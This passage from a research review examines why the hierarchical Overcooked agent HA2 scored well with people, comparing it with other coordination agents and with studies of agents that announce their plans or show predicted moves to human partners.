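Gessler and colleagues ran no study with human participants, but they describe what happens when a person plays with the agents that Carroll and colleagues released. If the person leaves plates on several counters, the agents may stand still in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion. A person can't tell what a stuck agent is trying to do, because it isn't getting anything done. HA2 may have earned its higher ratings largely by getting stuck less often. If so, people did find HA2 easier to understand, but any agent with equally broad training might have been rated as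 highly.

Wider practice doesn't explain all of HA2's advantage. On Asymmetric Advantages, the ordinary self-play agents in Gessler's experiment did as well with one another as with copies of themselves, yet HA2 gained more points over both end-to-end learners on this layout than on any other. HA2 may just be better at cooking there, since the end-to-end learners had neither its worker's bonuses nor its manager's mask.

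### What the ratings can and cannot show

People gave their ratings after playing, so a good round may have led them to rate the agent higher on everything. They also found HA2 more intelligent, which fits this explanation.

According to the conference slides, adjusting the subtask weights by hand improved both the score and people's view of the agent. The list of subtasks didn't change, so the improvement must have come from how the agent used them.

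But agents that score higher don't always get better ratings. BCP and HA2-BCP generally scored lower with people than FCP and HA2-FCP, yet people rated them better on every statement. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suggest that training with a model of human play may make an agent more human-like and therefore more comfortable to play with. Plain BCP has no named subtasks, so it seems an agent can become easier to understand without them. This evidence is weaker than for the main comparisons because different people rated the two BCP agents and the two FCP agents.

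People may have rated HA2 as more understandable because they scored more with it, and the existing data could help to test this. On Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, people did not score significantly more with HA2. If they still rated it as more understandable on those two layouts, higher scores would probably not be the reason. The published ratings combine all five layouts, but the researchers could split them by layout without running another study.

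### Evidence for a benefit specific to people

If people benefited from understanding HA2, its lead should be larger with them than with artificial partners. The 2023 study found this pattern with the earlier agent, which outscored the next-best agent by 27.8% with people and by 10.1% with artificial partners. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues argued that playing with fixed partners tests only whether an agent can adapt to them, whereas playing with people also tests whether they can adapt to the agent.

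The extra gain with people was much smaller in the later study, if there was one. One possible reason is that the 2023 agent, unlike HA2, did not switch subtasks midway, so a correct guess stayed useful for longer. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to test this idea. The 2023 study used only Asymmetric Advantages, Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination, the three layouts where people later scored significantly more with HA2. It also used a different set of artificial partners, including the competing agents.

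A comparison with the original FCP agent agrees with the 2023 study. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues list scores from earlier papers, adjusted to the same length of round. Strouse's full-sized FCP agent and HA2-FCP both scored 157 with a model of human play, but with people the FCP agent averaged 119 and HA2-FCP 165. HA2 may therefore have an advantage that only people can use, although the people came from different studies. The two scores of 157 may also not measure the same thing, because 157 is HA2-FCP's average over all three artificial partners, one of which acts at random.

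The results for individual layouts are mixed. On Coordination Ring, HA2-BCP outscored BCP by 68% with artificial partners, but the difference was not significant with people. Perhaps people noticed which way the BCP agent was going around the ring and adapted to it, which a fixed partner could not do. Biswas and colleagues warn that people can compensate in this way for an agent that doesn't adapt.

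The pattern was reversed on Forced Coordination, where HA2's leads were only 6% and 3% with artificial partners but were significant with people. This is the layout where each cook depends most on what the other passes over, so legibility could plausibly help there. The slower cook also limits the whole team, so a rigid artificial partner may have held every agent to about the same score, while people could keep up with a better agent.

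Understanding the agent may have helped people somewhat, but most of HA2's lead can be explained without it. None of these studies asked people to predict what the agent would do, so they did not test whether named strategies make an agent easier to predict, which is the first step by which they might raise scores.

### How to test the explanation directly

The missing comparison is between HA2 and an otherwise matching manager-and-worker agent whose options mean nothing to people. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, trained a manager-and-worker agent whose manager picks from five or six unnamed skills, depending on the layout. The worker earns a bonus when its moves differ from one skill to another, which keeps the skills from becoming identical. On all five layouts, this agent scored higher with artificial partners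 than an FCP agent trained with the same population. Twenty-four people also completed a study in which they played with it.

It would need changes to serve as HA2's twin, because its manager has a memory, it keeps each skill until a learned rule ends it, and it trains both levels together. A closer match would keep HA2's map, mask and separately trained worker, but replace the subtasks with arbitrary groups of tiles. One group might cover a pot, a stretch of counter and the dish dispenser, and the worker would be rewarded for using any of them. Both agents would need the same training partners and amount of practice. If the twin scored lower with artificial partners, the researchers could train it for longer, or use an earlier version of HA2, until the scores matched.

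People would then play with both agents. In separate, unscored rounds, the game would stop just after the agent picked up an onion, and the person would predict whether the agent would put it in a pot or on a counter. People should predict the agent's action rather than identify its selected subtask, because HA2 can switch subtasks halfway. Fernandes and Sardinha found that such switches made the agent's stated intentions differ from its visible actions.

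If people predicted HA2 better than its twin and also scored more with it, meaningful subtasks would explain HA2's success, as Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues claim. If people predicted HA2 better but scored the same with both, the subtasks would have made the agent easier to understand without helping the team. If the twin did as well on both measures, HA2's success would come from its structure and training, and the subtask names would be useful only to its developers.

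## Separating the effect of names from the effect of structure and training

Until someone builds such a twin, the evidence has to come from agents that share only some of HA2's features. Three things could explain its scores: it decides on two levels, its options match labels that people share, and it trained with suitable partners. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues varied the training partners separately. Switching from BCP's training partner to FCP's raised the end-to-end learner's average with artificial partners by about 30 points, but HA2's by only 5. Good structure and good training partners therefore seem partly interchangeable. But HA2's two levels always came with its labelled subtasks, so we can't tell from these scores which of the two mattered.

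### Two levels without names

In Hierarchical Population Training (HiPT), a manager chooses among low-level policies that have no labels. Loo, Gong and Meghjani (2023), in *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration*, used four to six policies, depending on the layout. The policy the manager picks controls the agent for 20 to 40 timesteps, or about three to six seconds in their games. Each policy is a whole way of playing, meant to suit a different type of partner, whereas HA2's options are pieces of the task, such as fetching a dish.

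The agent has to discover these policies for itself. It practises with 16 self-play agents, which earned extra reward for playing differently from one another, and with half-trained and untrained versions of each. Both levels learn together. To keep the policies from becoming alike, Loo and colleagues give the manager a bonus when the policy it picks acts differently from the agent's average behaviour. In the notation used for HA2, the bonus is

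Σ_a π_W(a | o, z) × log [π_W(a | o, z) ÷ π(a | o)]

where π(a | o) is the average of all the policies, weighted by the manager's probability of picking each. Suppose there are two equally likely policies and two possible moves, left and right. If one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the bonus is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. If both policies go left half the time, the bonus is zero.

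Loo and colleagues also trained HiPT without this bonus. They used the same partners to train an FCP agent, which has only one level. The scores below are averages over the five layouts.

| Agent | With unfamiliar self-play partners | With a model of human play |
|---|---|---|
| FCP | 136 | 123 |
| HiPT without the bonus | 134 | 116 |
| HiPT | 150 | 134 |

HiPT outperformed FCP only when the bonus rewarded its manager for keeping the policies distinct, so having two levels wasn't enough. The bonus mattered most on Counter Circuit, where it raised HiPT's score with the model of human play from 21 to 48.

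Seventy-two people then played with HiPT, FCP and BCP. Teams with HiPT averaged 19 points more than teams with FCP and 64 more than teams with BCP, and people preferred HiPT to both. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues give HiPT's average with people as 131, so FCP must have averaged about 112, which makes HiPT's lead about 17%. That is close to HA2's lead of at least 18.3% over its own end-to-end baselines.

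HiPT's lead over FCP was also larger with people than with artificial partners, where it was about 10%. The 2023 version of HA2 showed the same pattern, which seemed to suggest that people benefited from its legible subtasks. HiPT has no such subtasks, so a larger lead with people is only weak evidence that names help.

### Why the scores of HiPT and HA2 are hard to compare

HA2 averaged 165 points with people, 26% more than HiPT's 131, after training for about a fifteenth as many timesteps. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues credit HA2's human-aligned structure, but they say the table with these scores compares whole systems. The two agents also had different training partners and played with different people.

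The games also ran at different speeds. Both lasted 400 timesteps, but HiPT's took 60 seconds and HA2's took 80. HA2's players therefore had a third more time to react at each step, which could have raised their scores whichever agent they played with.

A second study of HiPT shows how much such details can matter. Ahmad and colleagues retrained it for 10 million timesteps instead of a billion and had 24 people play with it. It averaged 64 points over the five layouts, about half the 131 in the original study. The difference between these two versions of HiPT is about twice the difference between HiPT and HA2.

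The retrained HiPT also scored lower than FCP on four of the five layouts with self-play partners, and on all five with a model of human play. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this to the way HiPT learns its low-level policies. Only the manager receives the bonus for being distinct. The policies learn only from the game's rewards, so they can all converge on the same behaviour, a failure called skill collapse. In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026), the same researchers note that one skill may end up controlling the agent for a whole game, leaving the manager nothing to choose between.

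Their own agent, whose worker earns the bonus instead, averaged 95 points with the same 24 people and beat the retrained HiPT on every layout. Neither agent's skills had names, so the improvement came from how their agent learned its skills.

### Types of partner without names

HiPT learns its policies and its way of choosing between them at the same time. TALENTS, the agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), first learns what types of partner there are and then learns how to play with each. The method has five steps:

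1. The researchers record several hundred games between agents with varied habits.
2. One neural network compresses 50 timesteps of a player's behaviour into eight numbers. A second network uses these numbers and the current situation to predict the player's next 50 actions. The two train together, so the eight numbers come to hold whatever helps to predict the player.
3. A clustering algorithm groups stretches of play with similar numbers. Each group is a type of partner, and in one kitchen the best grouping had eleven types.
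4. TALENTS practises with artificial partners of each type, whose actions come from the prediction network. For each type it learns an adjustment that makes some of its own actions more likely and others less likely.
5. With a new partner, TALENTS starts by giving every type the same weight. At each timestep it compares what the partner did with what each type would probably have done, and updates the weights. It then plays its response to the type with the most weight.

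If p is the probability that a type assigned to the partner's actual move, the update in step 5 multiplies that type's weight by p^0.2 and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. TALENTS then keeps 60% of each weight and shares the remaining 40% equally among the types. Suppose two types each have a weight of 0.5, and the partner makes a move to which the first type assigned probability 0.8 and the second 0.4. The weights change only to about 0.52 and 0.48, but the first type now has the larger weight, and TALENTS plays accordingly.

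Sharing out the weight keeps every type under consideration, which matters if the partner changes strategy. The researchers tested this by replacing the partner halfway through a game. A version of TALENTS without the sharing step failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

In the TALENTS user study, 119 people played a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes and a time limit on each order. Everyone played three four-minute games, one with TALENTS and one with each of two baselines. The first baseline had trained directly with the original population of agents. The second, GAMMA, had trained with generated partners, as TALENTS had, but did not sort them into types. Teams scored significantly more with TALENTS than with either baseline. People also rated TALENTS higher for fluency and trust, but only the differences from the first baseline were significant.

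The comparison with GAMMA is more informative because both agents trained with generated partners. TALENTS's advantage therefore probably came from recognising types and responding to them. A test with different numbers of types partly supports this. TALENTS scored 866 points with eleven types and 651 with one, but it did slightly worse with four types than with one.

TALENTS has some options that people could name. Its experiments used 27 "high-level" actions instead of basic moves, and some of these may have resembled HA2's subtasks. But the types, which set TALENTS apart from GAMMA, are clusters of numbers that no player could have read.

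An earlier agent, MESH, learned its strategies from recorded games between pairs of people. In *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022) rewrote each game as a sequence of named subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup. They grouped similar sequences into strategies, which they did not name, and trained one policy for each. During play, MESH gives more weight to the policies that best predict its partner's recent moves.

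In a study with 125 people, MESH scored significantly higher than a BCP agent on Cramped Room and Forced Coordination, but not on the other three layouts. People rated teamwork with MESH as more fluent on those two layouts and on Asymmetric Advantages. One of the four statements in the fluency rating was about understanding and predicting the partner's tasks, but Zhao and colleagues summed the four answers, so the published result doesn't show whether people found MESH easier to predict. Still, the higher rating on Asymmetric Advantages shows that an agent can make teamwork feel more fluent without names and without a clear gain in score.

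TALENTS and MESH both adapt to the person, so their higher scores don't show that people could predict them.

### Varied training without a manager

An agent can also improve without a manager or explicit types. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a population of self-play agents in a wide range of computer-generated kitchens. They then trained another agent, CECP, with that population in the same kitchen range. CECP also learned to predict what the kitchen would look like one timestep later, which requires anticipating the partner's next move to some extent.

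Seventy-three people played with CECP and five other agents on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. CECP had never trained on either layout, while FCP and three of the other agents had trained on the layout they were playing. CECP scored significantly higher than each of the other five. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

The fifth agent had also trained in varied kitchens, but only with copies of itself. CECP's lead over it suggests that varied partners help even when the kitchens are already varied, though the prediction task may have contributed. The study didn't include HA2, so it doesn't show whether HA2 or CECP is the better partner. But it strengthens the suspicion that people would rate any agent with broad enough training highly, whether or not its choices have names.

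### The same movement with different choosers

In all these comparisons, the agents differ in both how they move and what they choose to do. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026) kept movement the same and varied only what the agents chose to do.

Their task was a first-person video game in which a person and an agent herd three to five cows into a circle in the middle of a field. A cow stands still until a herder comes within ten metres, then moves away. A herder therefore has to get behind the cow and drive it towards the circle. Every agent used the same movement model, a set of equations fitted to how people steer in this game. A separate policy told the model which cow to go for next, and the researchers compared three such policies:

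- A rule derived from human play picks the cow at the smallest angle from the herder, measured from the centre of the field, and skips cows that are closer to the partner. If several cows are almost in line with the centre, it starts with the farthest and collects the others on the way in.
- A self-play network learned to choose by playing with copies of itself. It earned reward for each cow in the circle and lost reward for time taken and for escapes.
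- A "human-sensitive" network had the same design, rewards and amount of training, but its training partner was an agent that followed the rule.

Seventy-one students took part, and 62 remained after exclusions. Each played with only one kind of agent: 22 with the rule, 20 with the human-sensitive network and 20 with the self-play network. They weren't told which kind they had. The researchers analysed the last 18 of 24 trials.

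They compared each player with people who had played the same trials in human pairs. One score, from 0 to 1, measured how closely the sequence of cows a player herded matched the sequences that 21 people herded. The other score measured how much of the player's path ran through parts of the field that people often crossed. The table shows the significant differences between the agents.

| Comparison | Choices, 3 cows | Choices, 4 cows | Choices, 5 cows | Paths, all trials |
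|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule above human-sensitive | 0.014 | None | 0.029 | 0.069 |
| Rule above self-play | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| Human-sensitive above self-play | None | None | 0.031 | 0.049 |

The rule was the most human-like and self-play the least. Their choices differed most clearly when there were five cows. The rule had an advantage because the researchers had derived it from people playing this game. But the human-sensitive network learned from rewards alone, and practising beside the rule still brought it closer to human play.

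The differences between the agents had little effect on how typically people played. Participants' paths were about equally typical whichever agent they played with, and so were their choices with three or four cows. With five cows, those who played with the rule made more typical choices than those who played with the human-sensitive network, by 0.052. The self-play group didn't differ significantly from either of the others, though the researchers had expected it to be the least typical. They suggest that people may have compensated for the self-play agent's odd choices, and speculate that those with the human-sensitive agent may have left more decisions to it.

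All three policies choose from options that a person could easily name, such as "go for the cow by the wall", so the experiment holds the two levels and the nameable options constant. It shows that an agent can have such options and still choose between them differently from people. A partner can learn from a label what the agent is doing now, but also needs to know how the agent chooses to predict its next choice.

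However, bin Kamruddin and colleagues measured only similarity to human pairs. They report no comparison of how quickly the teams finished, and they didn't ask participants to predict the agent's actions or say whether they understood it. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a more human-like agent is a better partner.

### How much credit the names deserve

HA2's networks don't use the English names of its subtasks, and the people who played with it in the original study never saw those names. But the subtasks divide the game where people would divide it, which might help the agent learn or make its movements easier for a partner to read.

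The case for easier learning is the stronger of the two. HA2 started with a usable list of options, while HiPT had to discover its own, and the version of HiPT with much less training mostly did worse than FCP. But there are ways to reduce training without a list written by people. Ahmad and colleagues' own agent, whose skills had no names, beat FCP after the same 10 million timesteps.

There is no good evidence yet that HA2 scored higher because people found it easier to understand. HiPT, whose policies are unnamed, beat FCP by about as much as HA2 did, and TALENTS and CECP also beat strong baselines when paired with people. Recognisable subtasks may still have helped HA2, since none of these agents differs from it only in its subtasks. But on present evidence, it seems reasonable to credit most of HA2's gain in score to its structure and training.

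An effect of names is more plausible in people's ratings, since they found HA2 easier to understand than the end-to-end learners. The studies of HiPT, TALENTS and CECP don't report a comparable rating, so it isn't clear whether an unnamed agent that played as well as HA2 would have seemed as easy to understand.

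## Telling the partner which subtask the agent has chosen

The people who rated HA2 in the original study never saw its subtasks, but an agent with named subtasks can tell its partner which one it has picked. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suggested studying this, because a subtask such as "put the onion in the pot" is much easier to communicate than a string of single moves. Fernandes and Sardinha tried it on Counter Circuit.

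When Fernandes and Sardinha continuously displayed the manager's choices in a pilot test, players were overwhelmed and concentrated on the game instead. The researchers then built a system that sends a message only when one of four triggers occurs.

| Trigger | When it applies | Example of a template |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The person is on the tile the agent is heading for, or one tile from its path | "Excuse me, I want to …" |
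| Critical path | The agent picks a subtask that the next soup depends on, such as adding the last onion | "I'll …" |
| Distance | The agent has walked a set number of tiles since its last message | "I'm going to …" |
| Change of subtask | The manager switches to a different subtask, other than "unknown" | "Now I'll …" |

The system fills in the template with the subtask's name. It then waits at least six seconds before sending another message, so a player gets at most 14 messages in an 80-second session. One group of players read the messages in a dark bar at the bottom of the screen, where each stayed for four seconds. Another group heard a computer voice speak the same words, and a third group got no messages.

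### What the messages did to scores and ratings

Fernandes and Sardinha recruited 41 people from their local academic community and kept the 38 who passed their checks. Most were keen gamers, with an average self-rated familiarity with video games of 8.1 out of 10. Each person played four sessions and then rated the agent.

| | No messages | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 14 | 10 |
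| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per session | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

Together, the two groups with messages averaged 114 points, against 125 for the group without messages (p = .136). The difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that messages lower scores. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4, which makes a large benefit unlikely for players like these.

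The groups with messages improved faster, by 9.3 points per session against 4.6 (p = .087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that messages may help people adapt to the agent, even if they don't raise the best score people reach. But these players also had more room to improve. If the scores are averages over all four sessions, the improvement rates imply that the silent group went from about 118 points in the first session to 132 in the last, and the groups with messages from about 100 to 128, nearly catching up. The messages may have distracted people at first, or those groups may have happened to contain more slow starters.

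The improvement result is also fragile. In a shorter version of the study, which Fernandes and Sardinha presented at a conference in May 2026, the silent group improved by 5.4 points per session and the p-value was .158. That analysis appears from its statistics to have included one fewer player.

The clearest result is that people who heard the messages felt less of a bond with the agent as a working partner than people in the text or silent groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Fernandes and Sardinha compared the groups on 13 ratings, so they required a p-value below .0038 for each one, and only the bond rating met this standard (p = .003). However, the conference version reported no significant effects on any of these ratings, so the result is less secure than its p-value suggests.

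All three groups played with the same hierarchical agent, so the experiment tests only whether announcing its subtasks helps. HA2's subtasks could make it a better partner even if telling people about them doesn't help.

### Announcing one thing and doing another

Fernandes and Sardinha think that the spoken messages led people to expect the agent to commit to a subtask, which it could not do. HA2's manager chooses a subtask again at every timestep, ten times a second in this experiment. Each message reports only one of these choices, and the agent may switch to another subtask before the person has finished reading or hearing it. One player in the text group noticed that, in the last two sessions, the agent often announced one action and then did another.

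Even a fairly steady manager would have this problem. Suppose it picks the announced subtask with a probability of 0.99 at every timestep. A text message stays on the screen for 40 timesteps, so the chance that the manager picks the same subtask every time is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. One stray choice does little harm if the manager returns to the subtask straight away. After a real change of plan, however, the message is false, and the six-second pause that keeps messages from overwhelming people can also prevent the system from correcting it.

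The text group got the same kind of messages but felt about as much of a bond as the silent group. Fernandes and Sardinha attribute this to text being easy to ignore. One player noticed the messages only in the last session because they had been watching the middle of the screen. A voice is hard to ignore, and it may also make the agent seem like a partner whose stated intentions are worth taking seriously. One player who heard the voice had expected to become more synchronised with the agent, but felt that the agent blocked them more in each session.

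This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The voice came from each player's own browser, so its quality varied, and Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that an unnatural voice could lower the ratings by itself. Only ten people heard it. The blocking trigger may also have lowered the ratings, because it made the agent speak when the person was in its way, and people may dislike hearing "excuse me" repeatedly, even from an agent that always does what it announces.

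A first check could use the game recordings to see whether players who heard more unkept announcements felt less of a bond, as they should have if those announcements caused the low ratings. A better test would be to give the same voice to HA2 and to a version of it that keeps its subtask until the next "interact", as the 2023 agent did. If people felt a stronger bond with the second agent, the unkept announcements would be the likely cause. If they disliked both equally, the voice or the interruptions would be a better explanation.

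Fernandes and Sardinha recommend making the manager commit to each subtask for longer, so that an announcement describes a plan. This could lower the score, since Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that HA2 performed better when it chose at every timestep. A less disruptive remedy would be to leave the agent unchanged and delay the message until the manager had favoured the same subtask for, say, half a second. The person would receive the message slightly later but could rely on it more.

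### An agent that finished what it announced

Announcements did not have this problem in the Minecraft experiments of Paleja and colleagues. The agent followed hand-written rules and finished each action before choosing another, so a status message about its job stayed true until the job was done. It first guessed whether the person was building, chopping or crafting, then used a small decision tree to pick a job such as "chop birch wood". After finishing the job, it put its spare materials in a shared chest and started again.

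The person had to build a four-level house from 89 pieces. The agent could gather materials and craft some items, but not build. People could always see the game from the agent's point of view in a corner of their screen. Depending on the condition, they also saw a status message, the decision tree or neither.

In the first experiment, 48 people answered questions about recorded games. The displays made no significant difference to answers about what was happening at that moment, such as what the robot was doing. The view from the agent's side already showed this. Both displays helped people answer questions about how the agent made decisions, such as whether it took account of the wood in the chest, and the tree helped more than the message. Only the tree significantly improved answers about what the agent would do next, compared with no explanation.

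The status message accurately named the agent's current job but did not clearly help people predict its next one. For that, they needed to know the rules the agent used to choose its jobs.

The second experiment measured how fast people built the house with the agent. The 30 participants each had at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft, and each played once with each kind of display. They wrongly believed they were playing with three different agents. Paleja and colleagues had also timed everyone building the house alone and, because the times fell into two clusters, called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

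Novices finished significantly faster with status messages than with the tree or no explanation. The reported statistics imply that the type of display accounted for about 30% of the variation in their times, after allowing for differences between individuals. This is a large effect, but the estimate is rough because it comes from 13 people. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without them, and the same calculation gives about 12% for them. Half of the participants also saw the agent's guess about what they were doing, and experts who saw it were slower than those who did not.

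Status messages helped novices build faster, although they had not clearly helped observers predict the agent. One possible reason is that the observers had nothing else to do, so they could study the view from the agent's side and see that it was chopping wood. A novice busy with a wall has less time to look, and a three-word message gives the same information at a glance. Experts may already have known what a helpful partner would do at that stage, so reading about it only slowed them down.

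Fernandes and Sardinha see their result as consistent with this, since their players were mostly experienced gamers and scored somewhat lower with messages. But their study had no novice group for comparison, and being good at video games is not the same as knowing this kitchen. The Minecraft result also needs repeating, because Paleja and colleagues divided people into experts and novices only after seeing their building times.

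Both experts and novices tended to rate the Minecraft agent as more intelligent and to feel closer to it when they could see its tree, although the tree helped neither group build faster. *Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023) also found that trust in an agent that explained its intentions seemed to be separate from how well the team performed. A good rating of an agent is therefore weak evidence that its announcements helped people coordinate.

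### Predicting an opaque agent from outside

A partner can get advance notice of an agent's behaviour even if the agent has no named subtasks. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network to predict the moves of two end-to-end learners, a self-play agent and an FCP agent, without changing either agent.

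For each agent, the researchers recorded games it played with copies of itself and with other agents at three levels of skill. They trained a network on these games to predict the agent's next three moves from the last ten timesteps of play, without access to the agent's inner workings. During a game, the predictions appeared on the kitchen floor as a trail of arrows and icons leading away from the agent. The game ran at five timesteps per second, so the trail covered about the next 0.6 seconds.

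Eighty-seven people took part, in three groups. One group saw no predictions, one saw the network's predictions, and one saw random arrows without knowing they were random. Everyone played with both agents in five kitchens, only one of which, Coordination Ring, was a standard layout.

Teams scored significantly more with the network's predictions than without them in four of the five kitchens, and the benefit held for both agents. Random arrows did not help, so the improvement came from the information in the arrows. The exception was a large kitchen called Clear Division, where one player naturally fills the pots while the other serves. Their paths hardly cross, so knowing which way the agent is about to turn helps little.

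With human partners, the network correctly predicted between 60% and 82% of the self-play agent's moves, depending on the kitchen, and between 77% and 87% of the FCP agent's. In most cases it was less accurate than with artificial partners, probably because people led the agents into situations that were rare in the training data.

People who saw the network's predictions also rated themselves better able to predict the agent's intentions. Compared with people without predictions, they were no more satisfied with the agent and did not rate the cooperation as significantly more efficient. This is the reverse of the Minecraft result for the decision tree, where opinions improved but building times did not.

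Of the studies so far, this one best supports the idea that people score more when they can predict their partner. The agents were the same in every group, so a better policy cannot explain the difference. However, the study only asked people how well they could predict the agent and didn't test whether they were right. The result also doesn't depend on names, since neither agent had subtasks and the arrows showed only moves.

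Several things may partly explain why the arrows helped when Fernandes and Sardinha's messages did not. The arrows updated constantly, so a wrong one soon disappeared. They appeared beside the agent, where people were already looking, and they showed a place, whereas a partner can't tell from "put the onion in the pot" which way the agent will walk round the counter. Wang and colleagues also used different agents and kitchens, had more than twice as many participants, and ran the game at half the speed.

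Arrows that reach 0.6 seconds ahead can prevent a collision, but they are of little use for deciding who should fetch the next dish. Wang and colleagues suggest that a future predictor could show the agent's current goal instead. Such a predictor might also suit HA2. It could learn from recorded games which subtask HA2 usually goes on to complete, and the system could announce that subtask instead of the manager's current choice. However, somebody would have to collect the games and train a predictor for each agent, whereas the manager's choice is available without this extra work.

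### Explaining the plan before the game

Some of Fernandes and Sardinha's players wanted to know more than the next subtask. One player who heard the messages said that the agent cooperated but could not really coordinate, and that ideally the two of them would divide up the work. A partner could explain a plan for dividing the work before play begins, when nobody is busy.

Pandya, Zhao and colleagues tested this in two computer games in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023). In one of them, a maze game, a person and a robot must each collect a jewel and take it to an exit. Each jewel is behind a door that stays open only while someone stands on a button, so one player has to hold the door open for the other. The pair can do this in several orders, and they lose time if they have different orders in mind.

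The researchers produced their explanations in four steps:

1. They collected many examples of joint play, each with a list of numbers describing the strategy.
2. They grouped examples with similar numbers, so that each group represented one way of dividing the work.
3. For each group, they looked for landmark states, which are situations that all the examples in the group pass through. In the maze, one landmark might have the person on the upper button and the robot holding the upper jewel.
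4. They showed the landmarks as a series of pictures, with a short description of each step written by ChatGPT.

The analysis covered 43 of the 49 people recruited. Before the first game, people saw either the landmark pictures, a video that paused at each landmark, an ordinary video of the strategy, or no explanation. In the maze, people with either kind of landmark explanation finished the first game significantly faster than people who got no explanation. The ordinary video did not help significantly, even though it showed the same strategy. People also followed the robot's suggested strategy more often after seeing the landmark pictures than after the ordinary video.

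In the other, simpler game, the person and two robots had to cross the same space without colliding. All three kinds of explanation made the first game faster, and people rated the teamwork as more fluent. The robots in the crossing game kept to the plan they had explained. In the maze, the robot first worked out which strategy the person was following and then played its part in it, so a person who ignored the explanation could still finish.

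These explanations gave people a reliable description of both players' jobs. They may also have taught people how to solve the maze, which would have helped even with a partner they couldn't predict. The failure of the ordinary video is some evidence against this, since it showed a solution too. But each maze group had only eight to fourteen people, and the direct comparison between videos and landmarks showed no significant difference in speed.

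The advantage did not carry over to a new partner. After several more games, everyone played with a robot that picked a strategy at random and did not explain it. People who had seen explanations earlier did no better than the others in either game. Pandya and colleagues suggest that by then everyone had practiced enough to adapt.

The robots in this study were also simpler than HA2. Pandya and colleagues first tried a robot that learned its policy from human play, but in a pilot study it completed one of the strategies with only a quarter of participants. They replaced it in the maze with a planner that moves from one landmark to the next. Like the Minecraft agent, the planner could act on its explanations because people had built it to.

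### News that the partner can use

A message helps only if it stays true long enough for the person to act on it, and if the person notices it and learns something from it that they could not already see.

In a kitchen experiment reported in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 68 people made burgers with an agent based on the language model GPT-4o mini. The agent could send messages of up to ten words about its plans. Different burgers shared ingredients, so a player who saw the agent pick up bread could not tell which order it was for. Messages should have been useful here, but players had difficulty noticing them.

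Yet the teams with no messages scored highest. Based on each person's best game, their average scores were 177 and 181 with two versions of the agent, compared with 169 and 170 when only the agent could send messages, and 164 and 165 when both partners could. Most people who received messages said they had trouble paying attention to them and watched what the agent did instead. Those who managed to read them said they had avoided repeating work the agent was already doing.

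In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) tested a display that people needed less. The person walked to one of several numbered stations while an agent tried to work out which one and bring the right tool. The agent ruled out stations that the person moved away from. One group could always see which stations the agent had not ruled out, another could press a button to see this, and the third could not see it. Among 279 participants, the three groups needed practically the same number of steps (p = .965).

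The display was accurate and up to date, but people already knew where they were going, and most could tell from the agent's movements that it was following them. Many people without the display had also decided to make their destination clear early on, which is the main thing they could have learned from it. People with the display described more deliberate attempts to guide the agent in their written comments, but their satisfaction scores were not significantly higher.

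Messages about some of HA2's subtasks would be more informative to a partner than others. If the agent is standing empty-handed in front of the onion dispenser, the message "pick up an onion" would add little. If it is carrying an onion past the middle counter, the partner needs to know whether it will stop there, and a message could let them know before its movements make this clear. None of Fernandes and Sardinha's four triggers checks whether the partner could already guess the subtask. The observer model in Dragan's legibility formula could check this by estimating how likely each subtask would seem to someone watching the agent. The system would then send a message only when the agent's movements left real doubt and the manager's choice had been stable for a moment.

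## Policies people can read and edit

A message about the current subtask doesn't tell a partner how the agent will choose the next one. Even HA2's designers can't read this from the agent, because its manager is a neural network. If the manager were a small decision tree, a person could trace each choice from the first question to the named action and change any rule they disliked.

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* describes an agent like this for Overcooked-AI. Its manager is a tree, called an Interpretable Discrete Control Tree, that picks named actions such as "get an onion". Its worker is a standard path-finding program that plans a route for the chosen action and replans at every timestep.

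### From a soft tree to yes-or-no questions

The tree takes 13 yes-or-no features of the kitchen as input, covering what each player is holding, the state of the pots and what is on the counters. None of them gives a position, so this agent, unlike HA2 in the earlier illustration, could not turn round in response to a person walking up to the counter.

Reinforcement learning improves an agent through many small adjustments, but a yes-or-no question can't change by a small amount. Training therefore starts with soft questions. Each decision node i calculates

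y_i = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(w_i · x − b_i)))

where x is the list of features, w_i gives each feature a weight, b_i is a threshold and α sets how sharply the node responds. The result lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the decision that goes down the "yes" branch.

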